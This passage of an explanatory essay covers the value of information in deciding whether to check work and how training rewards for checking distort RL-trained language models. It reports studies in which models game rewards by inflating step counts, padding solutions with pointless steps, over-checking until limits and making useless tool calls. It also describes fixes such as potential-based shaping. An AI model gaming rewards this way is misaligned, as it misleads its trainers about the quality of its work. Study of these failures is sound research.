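An agent may also act as if it were comparing costs and benefits without calculating either. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2022) ask when such a comparison can represent a person's decisions to stop thinking. In an earlier version of the paper, they describe the basic conditions as weak and intuitive, and conclude that the comparison is justified for a large class of problems. But those conditions guarantee only that some measure of value fits the person's behaviour. The decisions must meet further conditions for that measure to be the value of information. Penta and Alaoui (2021) extend this value-of-information case to people who anticipate their own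 later reasoning.

Alaoui and Penta give choking under pressure and an aversion to thinking as examples of behaviour that doesn't fit the criterion at all. Higher stakes should make thinking more valuable, so a person who thinks less clearly because the stakes are high isn't simply weighing the benefits of thinking against the fixed effort it takes. These cases limit how well the criterion describes people, but they don't show that people who choke or avoid thinking are deciding well.

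### Misjudging the error probability

An overconfident agent can follow the criterion exactly and still check too little. Suppose the agent in the running example believes that p is 0.03, but 20% of its drafts are wrong. It calculates that a perfect check is worth 100 × 0.03 × 0.8 = 2.4, which is less than the cost of 4, so it submits without checking. The check is actually worth 16, so the agent gives up an expected net gain of 12 on every draft.

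The opposite mistake does less harm here. An agent that believes p is 0.2 when it is 0.03 spends 4 on a check worth 2.4, losing 1.6. So an agent that can't tell which value is right should check if it gives the higher one a probability above 1.6/13.6, or about 12%. At that probability, its average estimate of p is 0.05, the break-even point for a perfect check.

Overconfidence also affects how the agent responds to a check's result. Suppose somebody else runs the noisy check from earlier, with a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and it flags the draft. An agent that initially put its probability of error at 3% would raise it to only 18%, below the 24% at which revising becomes worthwhile. It would therefore submit the draft, even though the draft is actually 64% likely to be wrong. Paying this agent to run the check would not improve its work.

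A defender of the criterion can answer that p stands for the agent's probability given its evidence, so the fault is in the belief, not the rule. That is fair, but the rule is then only as good as the estimate the agent puts into it. The agent should also count evidence about its own reliability. *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check* argues that someone who has worked out that a bill comes to $45, and then gets reason to doubt their reasoning, ought to check the sum again. In the terms used here, the doubt raises p, perhaps enough to make a check worthwhile.

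Other agents have no single value of p. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not hold in general under the plausible decision theories for agents with imprecise beliefs. Often the imprecision does not affect whether a check is worthwhile. An agent that knows only that p is between 0.1 and 0.5 should run the perfect check, since the check's net value is positive throughout that range. If the range is 0.02 to 0.2, the criterion gives different answers at the two ends, and the agent needs either a better estimate or another rule for choosing.

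### Benefits beyond the present decision

An agent can improve its estimate of p by checking some work and counting the errors. Suppose it has 1,000 drafts to deliver and thinks there is a 90% chance that its error rate is 3% and a 10% chance that it is 20%. Its average estimate is 4.7%, so a perfect check on one draft is worth 3.76, slightly less than its cost. If the agent considers each draft separately, it will never check any of them.

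If it checks the first 20 anyway, it loses about 5 on those checks in expectation. It can then keep checking if it found two or more errors, and stop otherwise. At an error rate of 20%, it would find at least two errors 93% of the time, and each later check would gain a net 12. At a rate of 3%, it would find at least two 12% of the time and then lose 1.6 on each later check. Checking the first 20 has an expected net value of about 920 because it leads to better decisions about the other 980 drafts.

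This still applies value of information, but to a larger decision than whether to submit one draft. Pettigrew (2024) compares such a series to a course of dental treatment, which can be worth starting even if some procedures make things worse on their own. But the agent has to suspect that it may be wrong about its error rate. An agent certain that the rate is 3% would see no reason to check the first 20, so somebody else would have to insist on it.

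A check can also help other people. At p = 0.02, a perfect check is worth 1.6 and has a net value of −2.4. Suppose a colleague is about to build on the work and would lose 1,000 if it were wrong. The colleague would otherwise run the same check, so a reliable record of the agent's check would save them 4. With this saving included, the agent's check has a net value of 1.6. The saving disappears if the colleague doesn't read the record, or doesn't trust it and checks again.

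The benefit of deterrence doesn't depend on what a check finds. Suppose a writer has an error rate of 3%, and an editor runs a perfect check on one draft in ten, chosen at random. Without deterrence, each check loses 1.6, or 0.16 averaged over all the drafts. If the prospect of a check makes the writer careful enough to lower the error rate to 2.8%, the policy makes up for this loss. A value-of-information calculation would not include this gain, because it comes from changing the work before the check. Deterrence requires a writer who expects the checks and cares about the result, so it is a weak reason for checking one's own work.

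Some philosophers also value a more secure belief for its own sake. Woodard, in *Why Double-Check?*, argues that double-checking can give people who already know the answer more certainty, more resilience and greater sensitivity to error. Anyone who values these things can count them among the benefits of a check, but must decide how much they are worth. Pettigrew (2024) points out that an agent who isn't certain will always expect some further evidence to improve its beliefs. Unless something counted against gathering more evidence, the agent would never have a reason to stop.

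Friedman (2019), in *Checking Again*, describes a person who turns off the stove, looks at the dial, looks again, feels the burner, phones a neighbour to check, begins to doubt the neighbour and phones a friend. Friedman assumes that so much checking wastes time, and argues that it is also a mistake in the pursuit of knowledge, even when every check improves the person's evidence. If Friedman is right, the prospect of better evidence isn't always a reason to keep checking, even for somebody who cares only about the truth.

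### Which objections refute the criterion

Only the objection from risk gives a different answer from the criterion when every cost, benefit and probability is correct. Anyone who accepts that Buchak's agents are rational has to give up the criterion as a universal rule. They can replace it with the more general rule that an agent should run a check if the best plan with the check ranks higher, by the agent's own standard, than the best plan without it. The two rules are the same for an agent that maximises expected value.

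A check can be worth running for its deterrent effect even when its value of information doesn't exceed its cost, so the criterion is false if taken literally. It holds if "value" includes everything the check brings about. The other objections don't require changing the criterion, because it can count computation as a source of information, the effort of deciding as a cost, and improvements to later decisions and other people's decisions as part of a check's value. An overconfident agent can apply the criterion to a false belief, but this is true of any rule that depends on what the agent believes.

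Stretching the terms like this is risky. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, uses the word "lore" for the view that every apparent exception to taking free information involves a hidden cost of learning. If an agent can invent a hidden cost whenever it skips a check, or a hidden benefit whenever it runs one, the criterion no longer rules anything out. The agent should therefore estimate these costs and benefits before it decides, in the same units as the loss. For a record, that means naming who will read it and which check it will save them.

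## What a fixed bonus for checking does

A trainer who wants an agent to check its work can reward it for checking. The simplest reward is a *fixed checking bonus*, b, which the agent receives for every check, whatever the check finds. The bonus lowers the agent's cost per check from c to c − b, but the true cost remains c because the check still uses the same time, money and computation.

Let v be the value of information of the next check. The check is worth running when v is above c, but with the bonus the agent runs it whenever v is above c − b. The effect of the bonus therefore depends on v:

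- If v is above c, the agent would have run the check anyway, and the bonus only adds to its reward.
- If v is between c − b and c, the agent runs a check that it would otherwise have skipped, and the check loses c − v.
- If v is below c − b, the agent skips the check despite the bonus.

For example, a perfect check is worth 1.6 when p = 0.02, and it costs 4. With a bonus of 3, the agent gains 1.6 − 4 + 3 = 0.6 by running it, although the check itself loses 2.4. The bonus lowers the minimum error rate at which the agent runs a perfect check from one draft in 20 to one in 80.

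An agent that already chooses its checks correctly can only do worse with the bonus, because any extra checks are not worth making.

### Three checks instead of one

In the earlier example of repeated checks, each check costs 4 and finds 70% of the errors that remain. The first is worth 11.2, and the next three are worth 3.9, 1.2 and 0.4, so the agent should stop after one.

With a bonus of 3, each check costs the agent only 1, so it runs a second and a third check if the results stay clean, and stops before the fourth. Out of 1,000 drafts, 200 are wrong, and the agent now finds about 195 of them instead of the 140 it finds with a single check. After revision, the errors found are worth 15.6 per draft, compared with 11.2 for a single check. But the agent runs 2.68 checks per draft on average, at a true cost of 10.7, so the net value per draft falls from 7.2 to 4.9.

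| Bonus per check | Most checks on one draft | Average checks per draft | True net value per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.09 | 1 | 1.00 | 7.2 |
| 0.10 to 2.76 | 2 | 1.86 | 7.1 |
| 2.77 to 3.62 | 3 | 2.68 | 4.9 |
| 3.63 to 3.88 | 4 | 3.48 | 1.9 |
| 4 or more, with a limit of 10 checks | 10 | 8.29 | −17.1 |

With a bonus of 3, the agent's gain from checking is 10.2 per draft if it checks once and 12.9 if it checks up to three times, but bonuses make up 8.0 of the 12.9. A trainer who watches only the total reward would think the agent was improving.

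Once the bonus reaches 4, the agent loses nothing by checking. Another check always has some small chance of finding an error, so the agent continues until it finds one or reaches a limit. The net value is about −17 with a limit of 10 checks and about −49 with a limit of 20, so the agent would do better never to check. Even a bonus slightly below 4 can make checking worse than never checking. At 3.9, the agent runs up to five checks, and the net value is −1.2.

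These figures assume the agent stops checking when it finds an error. If the bonus is above 4, the agent gains from checking even a draft it knows is wrong. It would then run all ten checks on every draft before revising anything, and the net value would fall to −24.

### When a small bonus changes nothing

A bonus changes the agent's behaviour only if the value of some available check lies between c − b and c. In the table, a bonus below 0.09 has no effect because the second check is worth 3.91, and adding the bonus still leaves the total below c. If the agent could run only one check and that check were perfect, no bonus would change anything at p = 0.2, because the agent would run it anyway.

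An agent that works on many different tasks will usually have some checks that are almost worth running, so even a small bonus causes a little over-checking, though the harm is small at first. If the values of the available checks are spread evenly, doubling the bonus doubles both the number of extra checks and the average loss on each, so the total loss is four times as large. This holds until the bonus alone is enough to make the agent run a check that is worth nothing.

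### Leaving the cost out of the reward

A trainer can give a bonus for checking without meaning to. If the reward depends only on whether the delivered work is right, the agent gains v from a check instead of v − c, just as if the trainer had subtracted the cost of the check and added a bonus of c. In the repeated-check example, the agent would again check until it reached the limit, for a net value of −17.

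The same applies if the reward subtracts only part of the cost. If computation makes up 1 of the 4 and delay the other 3, a reward that subtracts only computation has the same effect as a bonus of 3. If the trainer then adds an explicit bonus of 1, the total effective bonus is 4.

Under such a reward, the agent has no reason either to run or to avoid a check that is worth exactly nothing. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) suggests how training can encourage such checks anyway. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with rewards only for a correct answer in the right format, so extra reasoning did not reduce its reward. In each solution, they found the first sentence by which the correct answer had appeared, then counted words associated with checking before and after that point. Both counts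 rose during training, along with accuracy on competition mathematics.

Wei and colleagues trace the later checking to how GRPO, a widely used training method, assigns credit. GRPO samples several attempts at the same problem, compares each attempt's reward with the group average, and applies the resulting credit to every word of the attempt. Successful attempts repeated their answers more often than unsuccessful attempts at the same problem, so the repetition received the same credit as the reasoning that had found the answer. The reward included no penalty to discourage this repetition.

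However, checking after the correct answer has appeared isn't necessarily over-checking, because the model hasn't yet confirmed that the answer is correct. In the running example, four out of five first checks are on drafts that are already right, yet the first check is still worth running. Removing the later reasoning and seeing what changes is more informative.

Wei and colleagues did this with a method called Dynamic Rollout Editing. It cuts an attempt off soon after the correct answer appears, adds a short conclusion, and trains the model to prefer the shortened version. They applied it to three Qwen3 models that already reasoned at length, and tested them on mathematics, science and coding questions. The reasoning shrank to between 72% and 78% of its original length. Average accuracy rose by 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points on the two smaller models and fell by 1.0 on the largest.

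So about a quarter of the reasoning seems to have done little or nothing for accuracy. For the largest model, it may have added a point of accuracy. Whether that is worth the computation depends on the loss from a wrong answer. The savings were smaller on coding questions (8% to 17%), perhaps because all the training problems were in math.

Training without a penalty for longer reasoning doesn't always make reasoning longer. When Wei and colleagues trained the same three models with ordinary GRPO, the models' reasoning became 2% to 9% shorter.

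### A process reward for video editing

In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) tested what happens when a trainer rewards an agent's steps as well as its results. The agent edited short stretches of film trailers in four types of task: choosing the shots, ordering them, trimming them, and finishing the sound and transitions. The last type, Fine Cut, took the most turns. The agent had up to 100 turns per task and could use tools to look at frames, analyse sound and validate its files.

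They built the tasks from 49 films and their released trailers, and used 716 tasks for training and 81 from other films for testing. They then trained the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, for 50 updates with each of three rewards:

- *Outcome only*: a score from 0 to 1 for the edit that the agent delivered.
- *Fixed process reward*: the outcome score plus a score for each turn, with a constant weight of 0.5 on the turn scores.
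- *Decayed process reward*: the same as the fixed version for 20 updates, after which the weight on the turn scores fell to zero by update 30.

A second language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored the turns. It gave +1 for useful new information, a verified correction or real progress on the edit. It gave 0 for routine work, including rechecking something that hadn't changed, and −1 for errors and persistent repetition.

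This only resembles a fixed checking bonus. Many of the rewarded turns were not checks, and a check that showed nothing new was supposed to earn nothing. Training also compared each turn's score with the scores of other attempts at the same turn, so a longer attempt did not automatically earn more.

| Training | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts stopped by a limit |
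|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Fixed process reward | 0.334 | 0.239 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Decayed process reward | 0.447 | 0.293 | 100 | 6.2% |

With the fixed process reward, the agent made about three times as many tool calls as with the outcome reward alone, and 44% of its attempts hit a limit. Zhao and colleagues report that it kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a final result. After update 30, its process reward kept rising while its outcome reward fell. On the shot-choosing tasks, it scored 0.482, down from 0.657 before any training. An agent that chose every shot would have scored 0.478.

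The scoring rules for turns were meant to prevent this. But the repetition penalty applied only when the agent ran exactly the same command and got the same output three turns in a row, so the agent could presumably avoid it by varying the command.

The turn limit also shows why a constant c can understate the downside of checking. Looking at one more frame on turn 10 does very little harm, but on turn 99 it may make the agent fail the whole task, because a missing edit scores zero.

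Fine Cut was the only task type where the fixed process reward did better than the outcome reward alone. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because good and bad turns are more mixed in these tasks. The scoring model rated 17% of the untrained agent's Fine Cut turns as good and 36% as bad, while on the other types it rated 43% to 55% as good and 9% to 12% as bad. An outcome reward gives every turn in an attempt the same credit, so when an attempt has many turns of both kinds, it is less useful for learning which ones helped.

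The decayed process reward gave the best overall score. Most of its advantage over the outcome reward came from Fine Cut, where it scored 45% higher. On the other three types, the two rewards averaged about the same (0.568 and 0.559). The decayed run started from the fixed run's state at update 20, so those two runs differ only in what happened afterwards. This makes the comparison more informative, but each ran only once, and another run could have given different scores.

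After the process reward ended, the agent still made almost twice as many tool calls as the one trained on outcomes alone. Some of these calls may have improved its edits, but the outcome reward doesn't penalize calls, so the higher score doesn't show that they were worth making.

### Paying for tool calls and for steps

A bonus can also make an agent do more of something it does too badly to be useful. *Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that operates a computer by looking at screenshots and clicking. The agent can also give some programs commands directly through text-based tools, but it rarely does. In the study, it received a bonus for each new tool call that ran without an error, whether or not the agent completed the task.

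Within 23 training steps, the share of spreadsheet tasks on which the agent used a tool rose from 0.03 to 0.33, but the agent's accuracy on tasks outside the training set didn't improve. Almost all the calls ran, yet many did nothing useful. None of 23 calls to a find-and-replace tool or 16 calls to a format-conversion tool had the intended effect. The software still reported success, even when a search had matched nothing.

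This bonus rewarded tool use, which is not the same as checking, and it excluded calls that only read information, as most checks do. Still, the result would probably apply to an agent that checks badly. If its tests can't detect its errors, or it can't fix the errors they find, its checks have no value, however often the trainer rewards them.

Fan and colleagues gave the bonus only once for each combination of tool and settings, so the agent couldn't get more by repeating a call. Without such a limit, a trainer also has to worry about what counts as one check. Suppose running a set of 20 tests lowers the agent's reward by 4, or 0.2 per test, and the bonus is 3. If the whole set counts as one check, the bonus is too small to offset the reduction. But if the agent can run the tests one at a time and collect the bonus for each, it gains a net 2.8 per test and will rerun them until a limit stops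 it.

Language models have learned to exploit rewards for steps in a similar way. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a model to solve mathematics problems while a second model judged its steps. One version of the reward gave a weight of 0.6 to the verdict on the whole solution and 0.4 to the share of steps that were right. The model learned to split simple operations into many small steps, a behavior the paper calls *step inflation*.

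For example, the steps of a solution with three right steps and one wrong one contribute 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30 to the reward. If the model splits each right step into three, nine of the ten steps are right and the contribution rises to 0.36, although the mathematics is the same. Training rewards kept rising, but this version had the lowest test accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared.

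Another version divided the reward for each step by the number of steps. Without an added penalty, the model then did the opposite and put its whole solution into a single step. These steps are parts of a solution, not checks, and neither reward was a fixed amount per step. But as with a checking bonus, the agent decides where one unit ends and the next begins.

### The case for a bonus

A bonus can be useful when an agent hardly ever checks. Fan and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning, behaviour the agent never tries gets no training signal. In GRPO, the agent learns by comparing attempts at the same task. If it checks in 3% of attempts, only 22% of groups of eight attempts will contain a check. If a bonus raises the rate to 33%, 96% of groups will contain one, and the outcome reward can begin to show whether checking helps.

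The trainer needs the bonus for this purpose only until the agent checks often enough to learn from the results. In the video-editing experiment, the agent kept the early gains and avoided most of the later failures when the process reward decayed to zero, which supports ending the bonus early. But the right time to stop isn't obvious in advance, and Zhao and colleagues chose the decay interval after seeing the results of the run with a fixed reward.

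A bonus can also offset overconfidence. Take the agent from the previous section that believes p is 0.03 when it is really 0.2. It thinks a perfect check is worth 2.4, so it doesn't run one and gives up a net gain of 12. Any bonus above 1.6 would make it check. When its estimate of 0.03 is correct, that check causes a loss of 1.6 per draft, so the bonus is beneficial overall if p is really 0.2 for more than 12% of the drafts the agent puts at 0.03.

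The bonus works only if the agent acts on what it finds. With the noisy check, the overconfident agent would ignore a flag, so a bonus that made it check would lose 4 per draft. An agent trained for long enough on an accurate outcome reward may not need the bonus, at least on tasks like those in its training, because the reward depends on how often its work is actually wrong, regardless of what the agent believes.

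Finally, a bonus can stand in for losses that the outcome reward doesn't include. For example, if a trainer scores code by running tests, and the worst errors are security flaws that the tests don't cover, the agent has too little reason to look for those flaws.

The reward may also leave out benefits to other people. In the earlier example, a colleague builds on the agent's work, and a reliable record of one check saves the colleague 4. A bonus of 4 for the first check would make the agent account for this saving. But a second check of the same draft saves the colleague nothing more, so a bonus of 4 for every check would be too large.

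### Why one amount suits only some tasks

A constant bonus can sometimes correct the reward exactly. Suppose a wrong draft does 100 of harm, but the outcome reward subtracts only 20. The agent then values every check at a fifth of its true value. In the repeated-check example, it values the first check at 2.24 instead of 11.2. That is less than the check's cost of 4, so the agent never checks and loses a net 7.2 per draft.

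A bonus of 3.2 solves this by lowering the agent's cost to 0.8, a fifth of the true cost. The agent's gain from any plan is now a fifth of the plan's true net value, so the best plan for the agent is also the best plan overall. The agent checks once and then stops, because the second check seems to be worth only 0.78.

In general, if the reward counts a share s of the loss and all of the checking cost, the right bonus is

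b = c × (1 − s).

This formula doesn't include the error probability or the detection rate, so tasks that differ in both can still need the same bonus. But the bonus has to change if the cost of a check changes or the reward leaves out a different share of the loss. The table shows the effect of a trainer giving a bonus of 3.2 for every check on four kinds of task. All four use the repeated-check example, with a limit of ten checks.

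| Share of the loss in the reward | True cost of a check | Right bonus | Net value with no bonus | Net value with a bonus of 3.2 | Net value with the right bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 3.2 | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 100% | 4 | 0 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| 5% | 4 | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 7.2 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.8 | 10.2 | 7.7 | 12.9 |

The bonus of 3.2 is right for the tasks in the first row. When the reward includes the whole loss, the same bonus makes the agent check three times instead of once. When the reward includes only 5% of the loss, the bonus is too small to make the agent check. When a check lowers the reward by only 1, the bonus more than offsets this, so the agent keeps checking until the limit. If the four kinds of task are equally common, the bonus raises the average net value from 4.4 to 4.9, while the right bonus for each kind would raise it to 8.6.

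The formula also assumes that the reward subtracts the cost of checking. If the reward leaves out this cost as well as 80% of the loss, the missing cost already acts as a bonus of 4 per check, which is more than the 3.2 the agent needs. To correct this, the trainer should subtract 0.8 from the reward for each check instead of adding a bonus.

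## Other ways to pay for checking

The right size for a fixed bonus can vary by task. A trainer who can't adjust the bonus for each task can instead change what the agent must do to earn it. Any such rule should still lead the agent to stop checking when further checks are no longer worthwhile.

In the repeated-check example, if the reward includes the whole loss and the whole cost of checking, the agent should stop after one clean result, because the second check is worth 3.9 and costs 4. A fixed bonus of 3 fails the test because it leads the agent to run up to three checks.

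### Payments that add up to a constant

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a trainer can add rewards along the way without changing which policy is best. In their method, *potential-based shaping*, the trainer gives each state of the task a score, Φ(s), called its potential. The added reward at each step is the change in this score.

The proof is short for a task in which every attempt ends and later rewards count as much as earlier ones:

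1. Suppose an attempt passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to a final state, s_T. The extra rewards are Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), and so on. Every score in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).
2. If every final state has a score of zero, the sum is −Φ(s₀).
3. The agent doesn't choose the starting state, so this sum is the same whatever it does. The expected total reward of every policy shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

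The same argument works from any point in an attempt. From state s, the remaining extra rewards add up to −Φ(s) whether the agent submits at once or runs five more checks, so they can't affect its decision to stop.

The condition on final states matters because, if some had higher scores than others, the agent would earn more by ending in them, even if its work were worse. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) gives the condition for tasks of limited length and a version of the rule for agents that discount later rewards.

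### A bonus with repayment

A fixed checking bonus is potential-based shaping without the final deduction. Let the score be b times the number of checks the agent has run so far. Each check raises the score by b, so the agent receives a reward of b. When the agent submits, it enters a final state with a score of zero, so shaping deducts all the reward it has received for checking.

With b = 3, an agent that runs three checks receives 3 for each and repays 9 on submission. After one clean result, a second check would bring in 3 now and add 3 to the repayment. These amounts cancel, so the agent compares the check's value of 3.9 with its cost of 4 and correctly stops. Under the fixed bonus, the agent repays nothing.

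The repayment has to apply however an attempt ends. If an agent could keep its bonuses by running out of turns, it would be rewarded for doing so. Many attempts in the video-editing study hit a limit, so this is a realistic mistake.

If the extra rewards always cancel, they are useful only for making rewards arrive earlier. This may help an agent that learns from rewards at individual steps discover sooner which steps are promising. It doesn't help a training method that uses only each attempt's total reward, as the simplest form of GRPO does, because the extra rewards add the same amount to every attempt at the same task.

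Müller and Kudenko used reward shaping to speed up learning in simulated robot tasks, where the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing before that. A small vision-language model compared pairs of images and chose the one closer to the goal, and a second model turned these choices into scores. Mistakes in the comparisons can make the scores less helpful, but they can't change which policy is best.

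They also kept every score below 0.9. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and subtracts the current score, so the final step always adds at least 0.1. The checking example has no such safeguard. Early in training, an agent that must give back 9 on submission may avoid submitting, because it has not yet learned that it will have to give back the 9 anyway.

The theorem is about which policy is best, but training may not find that policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) examines when such guarantees still hold under common features of modern training, such as rescaling rewards or reusing old experience. Shaping also preserves any mistake in the original reward, such as leaving out the resources that checking uses.

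### Correcting the scores of a process reward model

Process rewards for language models often come from a *process reward model*, a second model that scores each step of a solution. Adding up the scores creates the same problem as a fixed bonus, because a longer solution can get a higher total.

Adding step scores to the reward can make a model much less accurate, as Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. With a reward only for correct answers, its accuracy on the MATH test rose from 24.9% to 30.6%. When they added the step scores, accuracy was 11.2% after the first round of training. The model had learned to follow its solutions with a long series of pointless steps, some consisting of a single word or an emoji. One such solution received a total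 reward of 146.

Their *Delta* rule rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step gets its full score and the last step gets nothing beyond the outcome reward. If the first three of four steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the step rewards are 0.1, −0.15, 0.95 and 0. They add up to 0.9, the first step's score, and adding more steps wouldn't raise the total. Accuracy with this rule was 30.7%, about the same as with the outcome reward alone.

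Delta is close to potential-based shaping, but its total isn't constant, because the agent writes the first step. An agent could still get more reward by choosing an opening that the scoring model rates highly.

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, removed this remaining dependence in two ways. The simpler way is to subtract the average step score in an attempt from each step's score. If four steps score 1, 1, 1 and −1, the average is 0.5 and the adjusted scores are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. The adjusted scores always add up to zero, so only the outcome reward affects the total.

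The other method adjusts process rewards after comparing attempts. It caps the process reward of an attempt with a wrong answer so that the attempt's total reward stays just below that of the best correct attempt. It also raises the process rewards of correct attempts to match the best one.

Forbes and colleagues tested the methods on about 84,000 existing solutions to 5,750 questions. Every line of each solution had a label of 1 (good) or −1 (poor), and about 52% of the solutions were correct. For each question, they looked at which solutions had the highest total of outcome and process reward.

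| Process reward | Correct, but below the highest total | Wrong, but with the highest total |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 44.8% | 3.2% |
| Delta | 0.6% | 13.5% |
| Average subtracted | 0% | 0% |
| Adjusted by comparison | 0% | 0% |

With the original labels, most correct solutions earned less than some other solution to the same question, often just because the other one had more good lines. Delta nearly eliminated that problem but gave the highest total to a wrong solution more often, perhaps because a wrong solution can still earn a reward for its first line. The other two methods made neither error. Forbes and colleagues didn't train a model on these rewards, so the results show what each reward would encourage but not what a model would learn.

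Subtracting the average reward per step from each step would also neutralise a checking bonus, provided the trainer credits steps with the total for the attempt. Suppose an attempt has five steps, three of them checks, and each check earns a bonus of 3. The average is 1.8, so each check keeps 1.2 and each of the other two steps loses 1.8, for a total of zero. A training method that credits each step only with its own reward would still favour the checks.

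Forbes and colleagues count any solution with a correct answer as best, regardless of the solution's length. To get the right amount of checking, the trainer would still need to subtract a penalty from the outcome reward for the resources each check uses.

### Counting the benefit twice

The trainer could instead reward the agent for each check by the amount it raises the expected value of the agent's best decision. Before the first check in the example, that value is −20. After a clean result it is −7.0, so the agent receives 13.0. After a flag, the draft is certainly wrong and the agent's revision repairs it only 80% of the time, so the value is still −20 and the agent receives nothing. A clean result has a probability of 0.86, so the average reward is 0.86 × 13.0 = 11.2, which is exactly the value of the check.

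But the agent already gains this 11.2 through the outcome reward, since checked drafts are more often right. The payment makes it gain the same benefit twice while bearing the cost only once. The second check is worth 3.9 but now brings the agent 7.8, and the third brings only 2.5, so the agent stops after two checks instead of one.

Net value per draft falls only from 7.20 to 7.12 in this example, because the second check was nearly worth running. The loss is larger for a perfect check at p = 0.03. That check is worth 2.4, but the agent gains 4.8 from it, so it runs the check, for a net loss of 1.6.

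The trainer can fix this by adding the final reward that the theorem requires. When the agent submits, its score moves to zero, which gives it a reward of 7.0 after a clean result and 20 after a flag. The rewards from score changes then total 20 in both cases, so they no longer affect the choice. Dropping the outcome reward would also work in principle, but then the agent's whole reward would depend on its estimated error probability. If the agent reported that estimate itself, it could increase its reward by sounding more confident.

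Counting the benefit twice is correct if the outcome reward includes only half the loss, because the agent then values each check at its full worth.

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) train models on mathematics problems and reward each step according to how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer. To measure that chance, they have another model, the *prover*, complete the solution from the points before and after the step. If the prover succeeds 40% of the time from before the step and 60% from after it, the step earns 0.2 multiplied by a chosen weight.

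They point out that if the model being trained were its own prover, training would go exactly as it does with the outcome reward alone, because the progress rewards would only repeat information the outcome reward already provides. Their reward doesn't subtract anything for extra steps, so counting success twice scales everything up equally and does no harm. If the trainer also subtracted a penalty for checking, giving the progress rewards a weight of 1 would recreate the double counting described above.

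A different prover adds information only if it is neither too weak nor too strong. A very weak prover fails whichever step it continues from, and a very strong one always succeeds, so neither one's results distinguish helpful steps from useless ones. Setlur and colleagues also report that when the trainer rewarded a strong prover's chance of success instead of the change in it, the models learned only to rephrase the question, since a strong prover could solve the problem from there.

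With well-chosen provers, progress rewards raised accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone, and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the training. A 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both a model of its own size and a 9-billion-parameter model.

These rewards were for reasoning steps in general, but they would suit checks in one respect. An agent would earn no reward for rechecking a solution that the prover would complete correctly anyway, so it couldn't collect reward through needless checks. But it would also earn none for catching an error that the prover would have caught itself, however valuable the catch is to an agent that would otherwise have missed the error.

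### Paying only when the answer is right

Another common rule gives the bonus only if the final answer is correct, so an agent gains nothing by running checks on work that fails. But the bonus still encourages needless checks on easy work, which usually succeeds whether or not the agent checks it.

At p = 0.02, for example, the final answer is right 99.6% of the time after a perfect check, so a bonus of 3 is worth 2.99 on average. The agent still runs the losing check, as it does with an unconditional bonus. At p = 0.95, the final answer is right only 81% of the time and the bonus is worth 2.4, so the subsidy is largest when errors are least likely. In the repeated-check example, the agent runs up to three checks whether or not the bonus is conditional.

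Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, tested a bonus of this kind. They trained a model to answer questions about where objects are in a three-dimensional scene, using a photograph. The model could zoom in on part of the photograph before answering, which resembles a check in that it uses computation and returns information. A correct answer earned a bonus if the model had zoomed in at least once. They compared this with three other ways of training:

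| Training | Attempts that used the tool by the end | Accuracy on the spatial test | Accuracy on a second test of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | about 2% | 59.2% | 76.7% |
| With the tool bonus | 100% | 59.9% | 74.5% |
| Tool forbidden | 0% | 58.1% | not reported |
| Outcome reward, with encouragement to vary | about 3% | 62.9% | 78.8% |

All the runs started from a model that used the tool in about 20% of attempts and scored 54.5% and 77.6% on the two tests. After training with the bonus, the model zoomed in on every question, but it scored only 0.7 percentage points higher on the spatial test than after training without the bonus. That is about one extra right answer for every 140 extra attempts with a zoom. On the depth test, its accuracy fell below the starting model's.

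The extra zooming also added little new information, much as a second check adds little when it has the same blind spots as the first. Partway through training, the model with the bonus zoomed in about three times as often as the one without it, but for both models, different attempts at the same question covered much the same regions.

The fourth method rewarded the model for varying its wording and choices whenever they became too uniform. This gave the best accuracy, although the model had almost stopped using the tool by the end. The same reward had no effect when the tool was forbidden, so Kim and colleagues conclude the tool mainly helped the model learn. Results on medical images followed the same order, at 46.3% with the outcome reward, 47.2% with the bonus and 48.8% with the reward for variety.

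Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, separate the good that such calls do from the harm. They tested two models with and without a zoom tool and counted the wrong answers that became right after a call and the right answers that became wrong. As shares, these counts correspond to the earlier terms d × q and f × h.

One of the models, Qwen2.5-VL, had not been trained with the tool before. At first, its tool calls spoiled 40% of the answers it would otherwise have got right and corrected 10% of those it would have got wrong. After training with only an outcome reward, they spoiled 4% and corrected 13%, so training mostly made the calls less harmful. If the rates after training applied to every question, a call would improve accuracy only when the model had more than about a 25% chance of being wrong without it.

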